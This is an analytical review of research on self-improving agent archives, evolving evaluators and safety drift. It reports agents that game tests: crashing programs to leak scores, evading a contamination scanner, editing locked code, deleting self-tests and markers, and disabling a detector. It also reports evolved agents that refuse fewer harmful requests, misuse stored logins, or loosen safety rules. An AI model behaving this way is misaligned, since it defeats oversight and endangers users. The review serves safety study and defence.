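An available exploit doesn't always lead to cheating. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an audit of 90 program-search runs in which 120 of 131 failed tests revealed where the evaluator's file was stored. No program tried to read that file. But in two runs, the model wrote programs that crashed on purpose, because error messages were the only way to get information back. One of these programs tested about 150 rules on data it had generated itself and returned the rankings in its error messages. Neither run obtained any hidden test data.

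*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-improving agents, because its models rewrite a whole scaffold. It let nine models see the answers to 160 practice tasks, then scored the finished scaffolds on 448 other tasks. A scanner looked for leaked benchmark answers in material from the web, but a separate audit of the full logs found that one model, MiniMax M3, had evaded it. Huang and colleagues set the affected results to zero and recalculated the model's score. With node 114, too, the automatic detector missed the problem and a check of the full record revealed it.

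Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Node 114's parent had been told to keep the markers, but nothing in the system rejected a child without them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a related failure in a search for better ways to manage a language model's memory. The model changed code that was supposed to be locked. The search software did not enforce the lock, and the default prompt did not mention it.

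Some newer systems add automatic checks. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, note that the easiest way for an agent to pass a failing self-test is to delete it. Their system therefore rejects a child if it lacks any of its parent's named self-test checks and fails to fix this in one attempt. A similar requirement for the markers could have kept node 114 out of the archive. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a broader check, in which a separate agent reads each program that passes the tests. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents. This prevents descendants from inheriting an exploit, but only if the reviewing agent recognises it.

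### A lineage that gamed its tests less

Proxy gaming can also decline as agents improve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI in which one research agent repeatedly rewrites another. Each version works on AI research tasks using scores it can see, but the system uses scores hidden from that version to decide whether to keep it. Over eight days, AIDE² accepted seven rewrites.

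The researchers then tested three versions on writing faster code for graphics chips, a type of task not used in selection. Each agent saw only how fast its code ran in isolation. The researchers then put the code into programs that train three kinds of neural network and checked how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as proxy gaming if the measured gain did not carry over to real use.

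| Agent | Share of 38 cases with proxy gaming |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Version from step 47 | 39% |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% |
| Agent designed by people | 39% |

These rates are high even at the end. In an earlier study of the same problem, included in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that 73.8% of attempts to speed up such code and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms produced gains without real benefit.

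The fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 cases to 12, which is near the limit of what chance could produce, and it comes from a single lineage. But it is evidence against the idea that selecting agents by a score must make them game scores more.

The private scores may have contributed to the decline, because a trick that raised only the visible score would not have helped a version survive. The rewrites may also have contributed, since the final agent reminds its model in every coding prompt that private tests will decide the result and that it should prefer solutions that work generally. The researchers did not test which changes caused the decline, or run the same search with visible scores for comparison.

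They also report that the final agent repaired a broken evaluator instead of exploiting it. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch that prevented the crash. The patch made the measurement more accurate, but it would also have raised the agent's score, so it is weak evidence that the agent preferred honest results. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, and another agent could use that kind of access to cheat.

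## The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluator along with the agents

A fixed evaluator stops being useful once most agents can satisfy it, and an exploit that works against it keeps working. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, developed by a team led from Cambridge, still chooses parents by their descendants' results, but it also evolves AI evaluators in the same archive as the agents and replaces the current evaluator when a better one appears.

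The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used her to illustrate the idea that species must keep adapting because their rivals do. Alex Iacob, the lead researcher, explains in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), that a fixed test limits how far an agent can improve.

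### Frozen evaluators, fixed labels and erased scores

Each agent in the archive is a hyperagent with at least two jobs besides editing its own code. One part does the task and another judges such work, so a writer comes with a paper reviewer, a prover with a proof grader, and a coder with a code reviewer. Children inherit all of these parts. The search then repeats a cycle:

1. It freezes a copy of the current evaluator. Until the next checkpoint this copy judges all the work that needs a judge, and no agent can edit it.
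2. Meanwhile, it tests the evaluators inside newer agents on fixed labels. These are human decisions on papers, human grades for proofs, or code changes already known to be good or bad.
3. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen evaluator with these challengers on the fixed labels. A tie keeps the old one.
4. If a challenger wins, the search freezes a copy of it, erases every score that depended on the old evaluator and recomputes the clade totals.

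The comparison uses the same kind of cautious estimate that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to choose its final agent. A challenger that has judged 8 of 10 labels correctly gets an estimate of 53%, while an evaluator that has judged 70 of 100 correctly gets 62%, so the challenger would not replace the evaluator.

Erasing scores can change which clade looks best. In this invented example, the search combines unit tests with a reviewer's verdicts:

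| Clade | Unit tests passed | Accepted by the old reviewer | Descendant score before | Descendant score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 75% | 60% |
| B | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 60% | 70% |

Clade A led only because the old reviewer gave its work high scores. All its agents stay in the archive, and it can regain the lead if the new reviewer also scores their work highly. In a control run that kept the old scores, replacing the reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90. When the old scores were erased, the correlation settled well below 1.

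Replacing the evaluator adds work because the search has to collect new verdicts on old agents. The checkpoints therefore come after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. In a run of 12,288 tests, they can erase at most about 16,000 scores in total, counting repeats. Checkpoints every 100 tests could erase up to about 750,000.

### How much worse a new evaluator can be

Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the fixed labels. If every estimate is within η of the true value, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* proves that

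Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The new evaluator's accuracy is at least its estimated accuracy minus η. Its estimate was at least as high as the old evaluator's, which was at most η too low. The new evaluator's accuracy is therefore at most 2η below the old one's.

Suppose η is 3 percentage points. The old evaluator is right 80% of the time, but its accuracy is estimated at 77%. A challenger is right only 75% of the time, but its accuracy is estimated at 78%, so the search selects it. Accuracy falls by 5 points, which is within the proven limit of 6.

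The guarantee is weak when there are few labels. In the earlier example, an evaluator with 70 right answers out of 100 had a cautious estimate 8 points below its observed accuracy. An η of 8 points would allow a loss of 16 points, although in practice much of the error cancels out when all the candidates have judged similar numbers of labels. The guarantee also covers only one replacement at a time, so losses could add up if the estimates shift between checkpoints.

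If the search instead tests every candidate on every label, each replacement must be a real improvement on those labels. Neither version of the proof covers accuracy on other work.

### Results against a fixed evaluator

The baseline, called HGM-H, combines Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search and keeps its evaluator fixed. The table compares the best agents from each system on tasks not used in the search:

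| Task | HGM-H | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long coding tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, short coding tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Writing papers, acceptance rate | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, four AI reviewers |
| Writing proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, three AI graders |

Each figure comes from a single search. The DeepSWE gap of 23 tasks to 21 could easily be luck. Both coders used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, and the gap shrank to one task at the high setting. At that setting, the same model with a simple human-designed scaffold solved 83.0%, between HGM-H's 82.1% and the Red Queen Gödel Machine's 85.7%.

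The gap on Polyglot is three tasks. The University of Cambridge reports that the search also used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) there. On DeepSWE, however, the search used 587 million tokens to reach its best coder, while HGM-H used 429 million.

The difference in paper writing is much larger and doesn't depend on a longer search. Finding the best writer took about five times as many tokens as finding HGM-H's, but an earlier writer, found with about as many tokens as HGM-H's, already had an acceptance rate of 38.8%.

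In proof writing, the human-designed prover averaged 4.07 and earned full marks more often than the evolved one, 55.0% of the time against 48.3%.

Smaller experiments give more direct evidence about replacing the evaluator. In one, a fixed paper reviewer judged only 78% of the labelled papers correctly. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish between good writers. When the reviewer could be replaced, the final one judged 52 of 57 labelled papers correctly.

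The corresponding experiment on proofs is less convincing. The full method's final grader matched human grades 67.3% of the time. Two control runs that kept the search's grader fixed produced graders that matched 56.0% and 65.7% of the time. The controls differ by almost 10 points, so a single run of each isn't enough to tell how much replacing the grader helped.

Only one experiment repeated its searches, running five per method. Agents in that experiment designed rewards for a simulated robot, and making the walking tasks harder during the search improved the agents' results on jumping. But the researchers planned those changes in advance, so the experiment didn't test AI evaluators that evolve.

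### Lenient reviewers on DeepSWE

The DeepSWE search replaced its code reviewer 11 times. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring the same work with different versions of an evaluator to see how selection has changed. The Cambridge team could do this because the final reviewer and an earlier one had both judged the same 337 code changes, and the benchmark's tests showed which changes were correct.

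| | Earlier reviewers | Final reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that failed the tests | 85% | 19% |
| Accepted changes that passed the tests | 89% | 47% |

The earlier reviewers accepted nearly everything, so they gave the search almost no information about which coder was better. The final reviewer caught more failures but also rejected more than half of the correct changes.

The winning coder appeared after only three of the 11 replacements, long before the final reviewer, so stricter reviewing probably doesn't explain its lead over HGM-H, even if that lead is real. Work on the reviewer may instead have helped the coder directly. For example, the first edit in the winning lineage had the reviewer look up relevant code before judging and also gave the coder a checklist of the task's requirements.

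The reviewers' scores on the fixed labels had risen at each of those three replacements, but the reviewers still accepted nearly every change, so they were not yet useful judges of the agents' own work.

### Reusing papers that an old reviewer accepted

The fixed labels for paper review come from human-written papers, so a reviewer can do well on them and still be too lenient with AI-written ones. HGM-H's reviewer accepted 45% of the human papers in the test set but 64% to 86% of AI-written papers, depending on the writer.

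To counter this, the Red Queen Gödel Machine collects the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted. In the next period, challengers earn credit for rejecting them:

score = ½ × good human papers accepted + ¼ × weak human papers rejected + ¼ × collected AI papers rejected

Take three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Good human papers accepted | Weak human papers rejected | Collected AI papers rejected | Score |
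|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 85% | 20% | 0.71 |
| Strict | 75% | 85% | 80% | 0.79 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

The strict reviewer wins, while the one that rejects everything comes last because it accepts no good papers. But with equal numbers of good and weak papers, the strict reviewer judges only 80% of the human papers correctly, compared with 87.5% for the lenient one. The 2η guarantee therefore no longer applies to accuracy on the fixed labels alone. It applies to the combined score, and the possible loss grows by δ, the most that a change in the collection can alter any reviewer's score:

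Q_next(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η − δ

This method changes which reviewer the search selects without retraining any model. The winning reviewer's instructions, which include "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone", existed early in the search. The collected papers led the search to choose the lineage with those instructions.

In the actual run, the reviewer's accuracy on the 100 human papers fell from 84% to 80%, and its acceptance rate fell from 42% to 32%. People had accepted half of these papers, so the new reviewer must have accepted about 31 of those 50, down from 38, and about 1 of the other 50, down from 4. HGM-H's reviewer was more accurate than either, at 88%.

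The researchers describe the bias as corrected because the new reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen Gödel Machine's own writers and 32% of human papers. However, it accepted only 10% of papers by HGM-H's writer, whose work was part of the evidence for the original bias. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the papers are equally good, and no human expert rated the AI-written ones. The collection includes everything the old reviewer accepted, so challengers also get credit for rejecting any good papers in it.

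### Fixed labels can miss an exploit

Replacing the evaluator can remove the credit that a lineage has built up through an inherited exploit. If agents used a trick to pass the old reviewer, erasure deletes those passes from the whole clade, and a new reviewer that detects the trick won't pass them for it again. But the agents stay in the archive, and if the new reviewer also misses the trick, they soon regain their lead.

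Whether the search replaces a reviewer with a blind spot depends on the labelled examples. Suppose a coder stops writing error logs, and one challenger detects this but the current reviewer doesn't. If none of the labelled examples has missing logs, detecting them doesn't raise the challenger's score.

The researchers acknowledge that poor labels can let evaluators drift and that good labels confine evaluators to what the labels already measure. They propose adding other objectives, such as rejecting the collected papers, and keeping the labels as a minimum standard.

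Other work suggests that removing fixed labels can be worse. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved a metric together with agents' skills, using a reference set of ten items. Without the safeguards based on those items, the metric became useless. Even with the safeguards, some skills gamed the rubric for written reports until a separate judge exposed the problem and the researchers added a check for it.

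Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, tested an adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine without labels, in short searches that started afresh for each task. These are average pass rates over three runs:

| Method | Workflow tasks | Banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, no benchmark scores | 31.8% | 41.2% |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, no labels | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| Verify by Doing, no labels | 37.0% | 49.5% |
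| Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with real benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Evolving the evaluator without labels helped little or not at all in the adapted system. Lin and colleagues' own evaluator did better by using tools to inspect the results, such as files and saved application data, but still fell well short of real scores. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) also updates an agent and its grader without labels. By default, it uses labels only to choose the final versions and decide when to stop.

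### AI judges also score the final papers and proofs

Hidden tests score the coding results, but AI judges score the generated papers and proofs. If these judges have the same bias as the evaluator that guided the search, they will overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues express the expected overstatement as

λ × (bias in favour of the final agent − bias in favour of the first agent),

where λ measures how far the final judge shares the search evaluator's bias. If the search raised acceptance by 15 percentage points through fluent but empty writing, and the final judges shared 60% of that bias, they would report 9 points of improvement that wasn't real.

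The main safeguard is to use several judges and check the results without the one that co-evolved with the agents. For proofs, leaving out the co-evolved grader lowers the evolved prover's average score from 4.33 to 4.03, slightly below the human-designed prover's 4.08 but still above HGM-H's 3.60. For papers, the average acceptance rates without the co-evolved reviewer are 43.7% and 25.7%, so the lead over HGM-H doesn't depend on that reviewer.

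The members of a panel can still share a blind spot, especially when they all run on the same foundation model, as these did on GPT-5.5. Using different models may not solve the problem. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making a judge work out its own answer first nearly eliminated the false acceptances, but a research paper has no single answer to compare against.

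The rise in acceptance therefore shows that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers. Human experts would have to read the papers to judge whether the research improved. The researchers list the lack of human scoring as a limitation.

### Most edits change code that both sides use

About nine in ten accepted edits in the Polyglot run changed code used by both the coder and its reviewer. On DeepSWE, 83% of the 52 accepted edits that changed code affected shared code or both jobs. The University of Cambridge researchers present this as an advantage because one good edit can improve both the coder and the reviewer.

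It also creates a risk. For example, an edit might make the writer add a certain heading and make the reviewer treat that heading as evidence of careful work, and descendants would inherit both changes together. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that such failures can accumulate because later agents inherit the altered code.

Freezing the evaluator gives some protection, because an edit cannot affect the judge currently in use, and the modified reviewer would first have to beat that judge on the fixed labels. But the example edit might pass that test, because overvaluing one heading would not lower a reviewer's score on human papers that never use it. Collecting accepted AI papers could expose the trick later, if some challenger learned to reject them.

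The researchers also use separate data for creating agents, selecting them and testing the final ones. The meta agent never sees the results used for selection, and on DeepSWE it cannot edit the scoring program. Neither the coder nor the reviewer sees the benchmark's tests. These measures make it harder to tamper with scores directly or write code just to pass particular tests. But a writer and a reviewer could still evolve the same mistaken idea of a good paper, and the meta agent can read the reviewer's instructions in the workspace it edits.

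## What happens to safety behaviour that the score does not measure

Traits that matter for oversight, such as complete logs, readable code and refusal of unsafe requests, can become more or less common during a search even if they add nothing to the score. This can happen because the search copies some agents more often than others, and because each copy is edited.

### How a trait can disappear

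Suppose some agents in an archive log every command they run. If logging uses part of their time limit, agents that stop logging will solve a few more tasks, and the search will favour them.

Logging can also be lost by accident, even if it has no effect on the score. An agent that rewrites its command-line tool might leave out the line that writes to the log. If 5% of edits break logging and no edit restores it, about half of lineages will still have it after 14 generations.

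In hitchhiking, the trait disappears because an ancestor that lacked it succeeded for another reason. Suppose an agent that no longer keeps logs invents a much better editing tool. The search expands its line repeatedly, and its descendants inherit both the tool and the lack of logging. In most archive systems, a child copies the whole scaffold of a single parent, so only a later edit can restore logging.

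Choosing parents by their descendants' scores could make hitchhiking more common. This method directs more of the budget to a few productive clades, so more of the archive lacks whatever their ancestors lacked. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

### Separating selection from faulty inheritance

In 1970 George Price, an American chemist who had taken up population genetics, published an equation that splits any change in a trait into two parts:

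Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is 1 for an agent that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, so the average, z̄, is the share of agents with the trait. An agent's w is its number of children divided by the average number per agent. Δz is the average z of an agent's children minus the agent's own z. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when agents with the trait have fewer children on average, and E is the average over all agents.

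Suppose half the agents keep complete logs but receive only 40% of the expansions, and 5% of their children stop keeping complete logs. The other agents' children never start.

| | Agents with complete logs | Agents without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents | 50% | 50% |
| Share of expansions | 40% | 60% |
| w | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Δz | −0.05 | 0 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.10. The other term is 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.02. Selection therefore removes 10 percentage points and faulty inheritance removes 2, so the share of new agents with complete logs falls from 50% to 38%. The share in the whole archive falls more slowly because the old agents are still there. If the search added 20 new agents to 20 old ones, the archive's share would be 44%.

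The equation doesn't explain why agents with logs received fewer expansions. The covariance would be the same whether logging slowed those agents down or the loss of logging was simply inherited along with a better tool. To find out, researchers could restore logging in the successful agents and test them again. If their scores stayed the same, logging could be restored without hurting their performance.

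A trait that helps self-modification could spread instead. Readable code might do so, because the foundation model has to understand a scaffold to edit it. If half the agents have readable code and receive half the expansions, but 70% of their children still work, compared with 50% for the rest, then 58% of the new working agents would have a parent with readable code. Even if 5% of those children lost the trait, its share would rise from 50% to 55%. An agent's own score might never reflect this benefit, but its descendant score would, provided the easier edits led to better agents. Code that is easy for a model to read may still be hard for a person to read.

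### Safeguards with and without a cost

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied both accidental loss and selection. The researchers wrote four safety rules into an agent's scaffold and, in most runs, proposed deleting one rule in each generation. An acceptance test that compared parent and child, usually on 40 tasks, determined whether the deletion was kept. Each run followed a single line of descent, with no archive.

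In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the agent's notes sometimes contained another user's login details, which the rules told it not to use. The rules had little effect on the score. When the test accepted any child with a higher score, it let through 48% of the deletions of the rules, and five of the six runs ended with an agent that misused the login details in more than 5% of the trap tasks. When the test required a statistically significant gain, it let through only 4% of the deletions, and all six runs ended with a safe agent.

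The significance test worked less well when the rules made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. In another simulation, the agent had three steps to clear out old data, and rules such as asking the owner first used up steps. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. Deleting a rule now really improved performance, and 7 of 12 runs lost their protection despite the significance test.

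More testing made this problem worse. When one rule lowered the score by 15 percentage points, all six runs with 20-task comparisons stayed safe, while all six with 40-task comparisons became unsafe. Better measurement therefore reduces accidental loss of safeguards but makes a search more likely to remove those that lower the score. Pooling test results across a clade also improves measurement, so selecting by descendant scores might have the same effect.

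The researchers planted most of the deletions, so these rates don't measure how often agents would remove safeguards themselves. In 18 runs, a model rewrote the scaffold freely to make it cheaper. It rarely deleted whole rules but loosened the checks inside some. The rewritten rules let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals when So and colleagues tested them one at a time.

### Improved agents that refused fewer harmful requests

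*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether safety declines after changes to an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow.

In tests of systems whose models train on tasks they generate themselves, every model became less safe, and the decline was gradual in two training runs of 200 steps. Most archive systems avoid this particular risk because their foundation models stay frozen.

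The memory result is more relevant to hyperagents, because they also leave notes for their descendants and could have the same problem. A coding agent called SE-Agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes but only 54.4% with them, although the model itself had not changed. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

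In a simulated customer-service job, an agent with memory behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned from its memory to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

The workflow experiment is the one most like an archive of agents. AFlow, a system that searches a tree of possible workflows, spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for short Python exercises. The refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model choose the best. This design looked harmless, but the model tended to choose the most complete answer. For example, it would choose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

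Choosing among three attempts could account for much of the fall in refusals. If the model always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were also independent, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 5%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is a rough estimate.

Here the same change produces both the useful effect and the harmful one, which biologists call pleiotropy rather than hitchhiking. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on SWE-bench also generates several solutions and has a model choose among them. Its developers report no test of whether this affected refusals.

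The tool experiments are weaker evidence of decline because there is no earlier score to compare their results with. In 25 test cases, agents made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, agents often made or used tools carelessly, behaving unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, with an average of 65.5%.

Simple instructions only partly restored the agents' refusal rates. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references raised its rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, and adding a safety reminder to AFlow's final workflow raised its rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Both rates remained well below their levels before self-improvement.

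### SEABench compares each agent with one that did not evolve

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants a series of ordinary tasks and let them update their instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off updates and ran safety tests on each assistant and on a copy that had never updated itself. The assistants worked with 89 files about a fictional person, including emails, medical records and bank details.

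The evolved assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the others failed none. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers selected and rewrote tests to find ones that only the evolved assistant would fail. Across all the test versions the researchers tried, the evolved assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). That difference is too large to be luck, but it comes from a search for failures, so it can't show how often failures would occur in normal use.

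The assistants also became more useful, completing 47.2% of the test tasks compared with 35.7% for those without updates. Sometimes the same change made an assistant more useful and less safe. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, instead of by default. Assistants that updated their tools failed 56% of the selected safety tests, compared with 39% for those that updated their instructions and 37% for those that updated their memory.

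An AI judge decided whether each failure could have come from an earlier update. But Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison links failures only to self-evolution as a whole. To attribute a failure to a particular update, they would need to compare two agents that differed only in that update.

An archive stores every parent alongside its children, so researchers could run the same safety tests on both to find which edit changed their safety behaviour. SEABench's assistants had no archive and did not use descendant scores.

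The researchers also tried to catch failures by monitoring the reasoning that one model, Kimi K2.5, wrote before it answered. The monitor caught 56 of 79 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the failures that involved tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the fault was in the tool's code.

### How far these findings generalise

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues call selection a "possible mechanism of endogenous drift", meaning drift that arises without an attacker. They argue that an update can succeed on one task while relying on safety assumptions that fail elsewhere. They do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

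It remains unclear how common such drift is. Das and colleagues searched for failures, So and colleagues planted most of the deletions they studied, and Shao and colleagues tested only a few systems. None of them followed safety traits through an archive that selects parents by their descendants' scores.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim: that a society of AI agents cannot keep improving in complete isolation and also stay safe. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, from which they collected examples of agents encouraging one another's false or dangerous ideas. Their theoretical argument makes these assumptions:

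1. After the start, no information about human safety standards reaches the system.
2. In each round, the agents retrain their models only on a limited sample of the group's own output.
3. A behaviour becomes less likely if neither it nor anything similar appears in that sample.

If a safe response makes up a fraction p of the output, the probability that a sample of N responses does not include it is (1 − p)^N. A sample of 1,000 would leave out a response that occurs once in 1,000 outputs 37% of the time. Leaving it out repeatedly would make it even rarer.

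The argument depends heavily on the third assumption, which presupposes that unsampled safe behaviour fades. Even with that assumption, the argument shows only a pressure towards decline once some safe behaviour has become rare, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's full title that safety is "always vanishing".

The argument also doesn't apply directly to most archive systems, because their foundation models stay frozen and tests written by people influence every round. But coding tests carry little information about safety, so a search may still do nothing to maintain a safeguard in the scaffold.

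### An archive that kept unsafe programs

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an archive. The experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for sampling parents and updating the archive, but evolved programs that check permissions before acting. A fixed model made all the edits, so the programs did not improve themselves.

Some evolved programs saved money by storing a permission and reusing it instead of checking every time. This was safe under the original rules, and the programs passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that a permission could lapse without changing the information the programs used to check their stored copies.

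In 22 of 48 runs, the search went on ranking an unsafe program first until the end of the run, after 100 edits. Each of those archives contained a correct program, but the unsafe one had better scores from before the change. Testing the archive again and replacing the old scores solved most of the problem. These are the results after 60 edits:

| Scores used by the search | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on separately designed tests |
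|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| New scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

In a related experiment with 72 runs, retesting only the parents did not change the final programs, and 22 were still unsafe. Testing the programs that the system was about to use reduced the number of unsafe programs to zero on the same tests.

An archive search could have the same problem if it keeps old results after conditions change. Using descendant scores could spread the problem further, because an unsafe program's old passes also count towards its ancestors' scores. The Red Queen Gödel Machine guards against a similar problem by erasing scores when it replaces an evaluator.

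### What the developers of archive systems did about safety

| System | Main safeguards | Safety checks on the evolved agents |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Sandbox, time limits, limited network access, monitoring of code changes | Monitoring found no harmful behaviour |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Sandbox | None named in its ethics statement |
| Hyperagents | Sandbox, limits on time and computing power, published logs, human oversight | None named in its safety discussion |
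| Mendel Gödel Machine | Sandbox with no network access | No dedicated safety audit |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, and that the code could become too complex for people to understand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agents might change in unexpected ways, and suggest that clade-metaproductivity (CMP) could help researchers study how such agents tend to change.

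In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues add that agents may eventually change faster than people can check them. They also point out that an agent can amplify human biases if it learns to predict past human decisions, as their paper reviewer did. In their view, keeping the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents fixed improves safety and stability but limits what the system can change about itself.

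These safeguards mostly limit the damage an agent can do during the search. They don't preserve its safety traits, and the sandbox may be gone once someone deploys the agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* addresses this most explicitly, warning that a bad edit can persist in later descendants and that any wider use needs a new safety review.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers looked for harmful behaviour in logs and code changes, which is useful but could miss a gradual decline in safety behaviour. An agent might become less likely than its ancestor to refuse harmful requests, but the logs would not show this if it received none during the search. Giving the first and final agents the same set of harmful requests would measure the change directly and take little compute compared with a full run.

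### Safety tests as a condition of entry

The Darwin Gödel Machine already refuses entry to any child that can no longer edit code. A search could do the same with children that stop logging or that accept harmful requests. So and colleagues tried several such conditions in AppWorld, again without an archive. They also ran the final agents on a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, to see whether the remaining safeguards would still work:

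| Condition for accepting a child | Runs that ended unsafe | Misuse of login details on the weaker model | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 5 of 6 | 48% | 36% |
| Higher score, and safe in 120 test runs | 0 of 6 | 21% | 44% |
| Higher score, and safe without any one of its rules | 0 of 6 | 4% | 37% |
| Significantly higher score | 0 of 6 | 0.4% | 39% |

The starting agent solved 40% of the ordinary tasks, so none of the conditions had a clear cost in performance here.

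With ordinary safety tests, the agents stayed safe on the original model but often lost their backup safeguards. Either of two rules was enough to prevent misuse on that model, so deleting one made no visible difference. On the weaker model, safety depended mainly on one of these rules, and misuse appeared when that rule was missing.

Testing the child with each rule removed in turn catches this, because it shows whether the remaining rules are still enough. In the simulation where rules used up scarce steps, this condition kept every run safe but lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 35 percentage points.

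Safety testing could be the main expense in a large archive. One of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's main runs had roughly 55 agents. Giving each one 120 safety runs would have required 6,600 in total, more than eight times the 800 coding tests in that run. A search could save money by fully testing only the agents it is about to expand or return.

### Safety as part of the score

Adding safety to the score gives safer agents an advantage, but a large enough gain in another part of the score can outweigh a loss of safety. Suppose coding counts for 90% of the score and complete logs for 10%. An edit that removes the logs but raises the coding result by 12 percentage points gains 10.8 points and loses 10, so the agent without logs scores higher. Making complete logs a condition of entry would exclude that agent however well it coded.

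The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers suggest including safety in the evaluation. In a side experiment, they scored agents on one safety problem, inventing tool results, and the top-scoring agent had disabled the detector. None of these studies ran a full archive search with a score that combined safety and coding, so the effect on coding performance is unknown.

### Parts that agents cannot edit

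Making safety rules read-only prevents both accidental deletion and selection against them. In four runs, So and colleagues tried this while a model freely rewrote the rest of the scaffold. All four kept the rules intact and had the best task performance of the runs with free rewriting. On the weaker model, the final agents misused login details only 1.9% of the time.

In the simulation with scarce steps, the researchers protected only the rule that made the agent ask before deleting anything. All six runs stayed safe, and performance on ordinary tasks fell by 5 percentage points, compared with 35 when every remaining rule had to have a backup.

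Agents can undermine a protected rule by changing something else. One agent, for example, added advice against making extra account checks. In three runs with GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, the final agents kept every safety rule word for word, but two gained an instruction to log in with the stored details. These two caused no harm when run on the original model. On the weaker model, one misused the details in 2 of 40 attempts and the other in 5 of 40.

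Node 114 likewise removed the markers that its detector relied on. Protecting a safeguard therefore also requires protecting the information it needs. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests a permanent component that could inspect the rest of the agent and stop it, but does not test one.

### Withdrawing an ancestor and all its descendants

If researchers discover a serious flaw in an old agent, they could remove its whole clade from the archive. In the invented archive of agents A to F, removing C's clade would remove half the agents: C, E and F. E and F each passed 6 of 10 tests, while B, which would remain, passed 7. The search would also have to subtract the clade's results from A's record, lowering A's descendant score from 47% to 40%.

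None of these studies measures the effect of withdrawing a clade. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on repairing descendants or on what happens when adaptation resumes after a repair.

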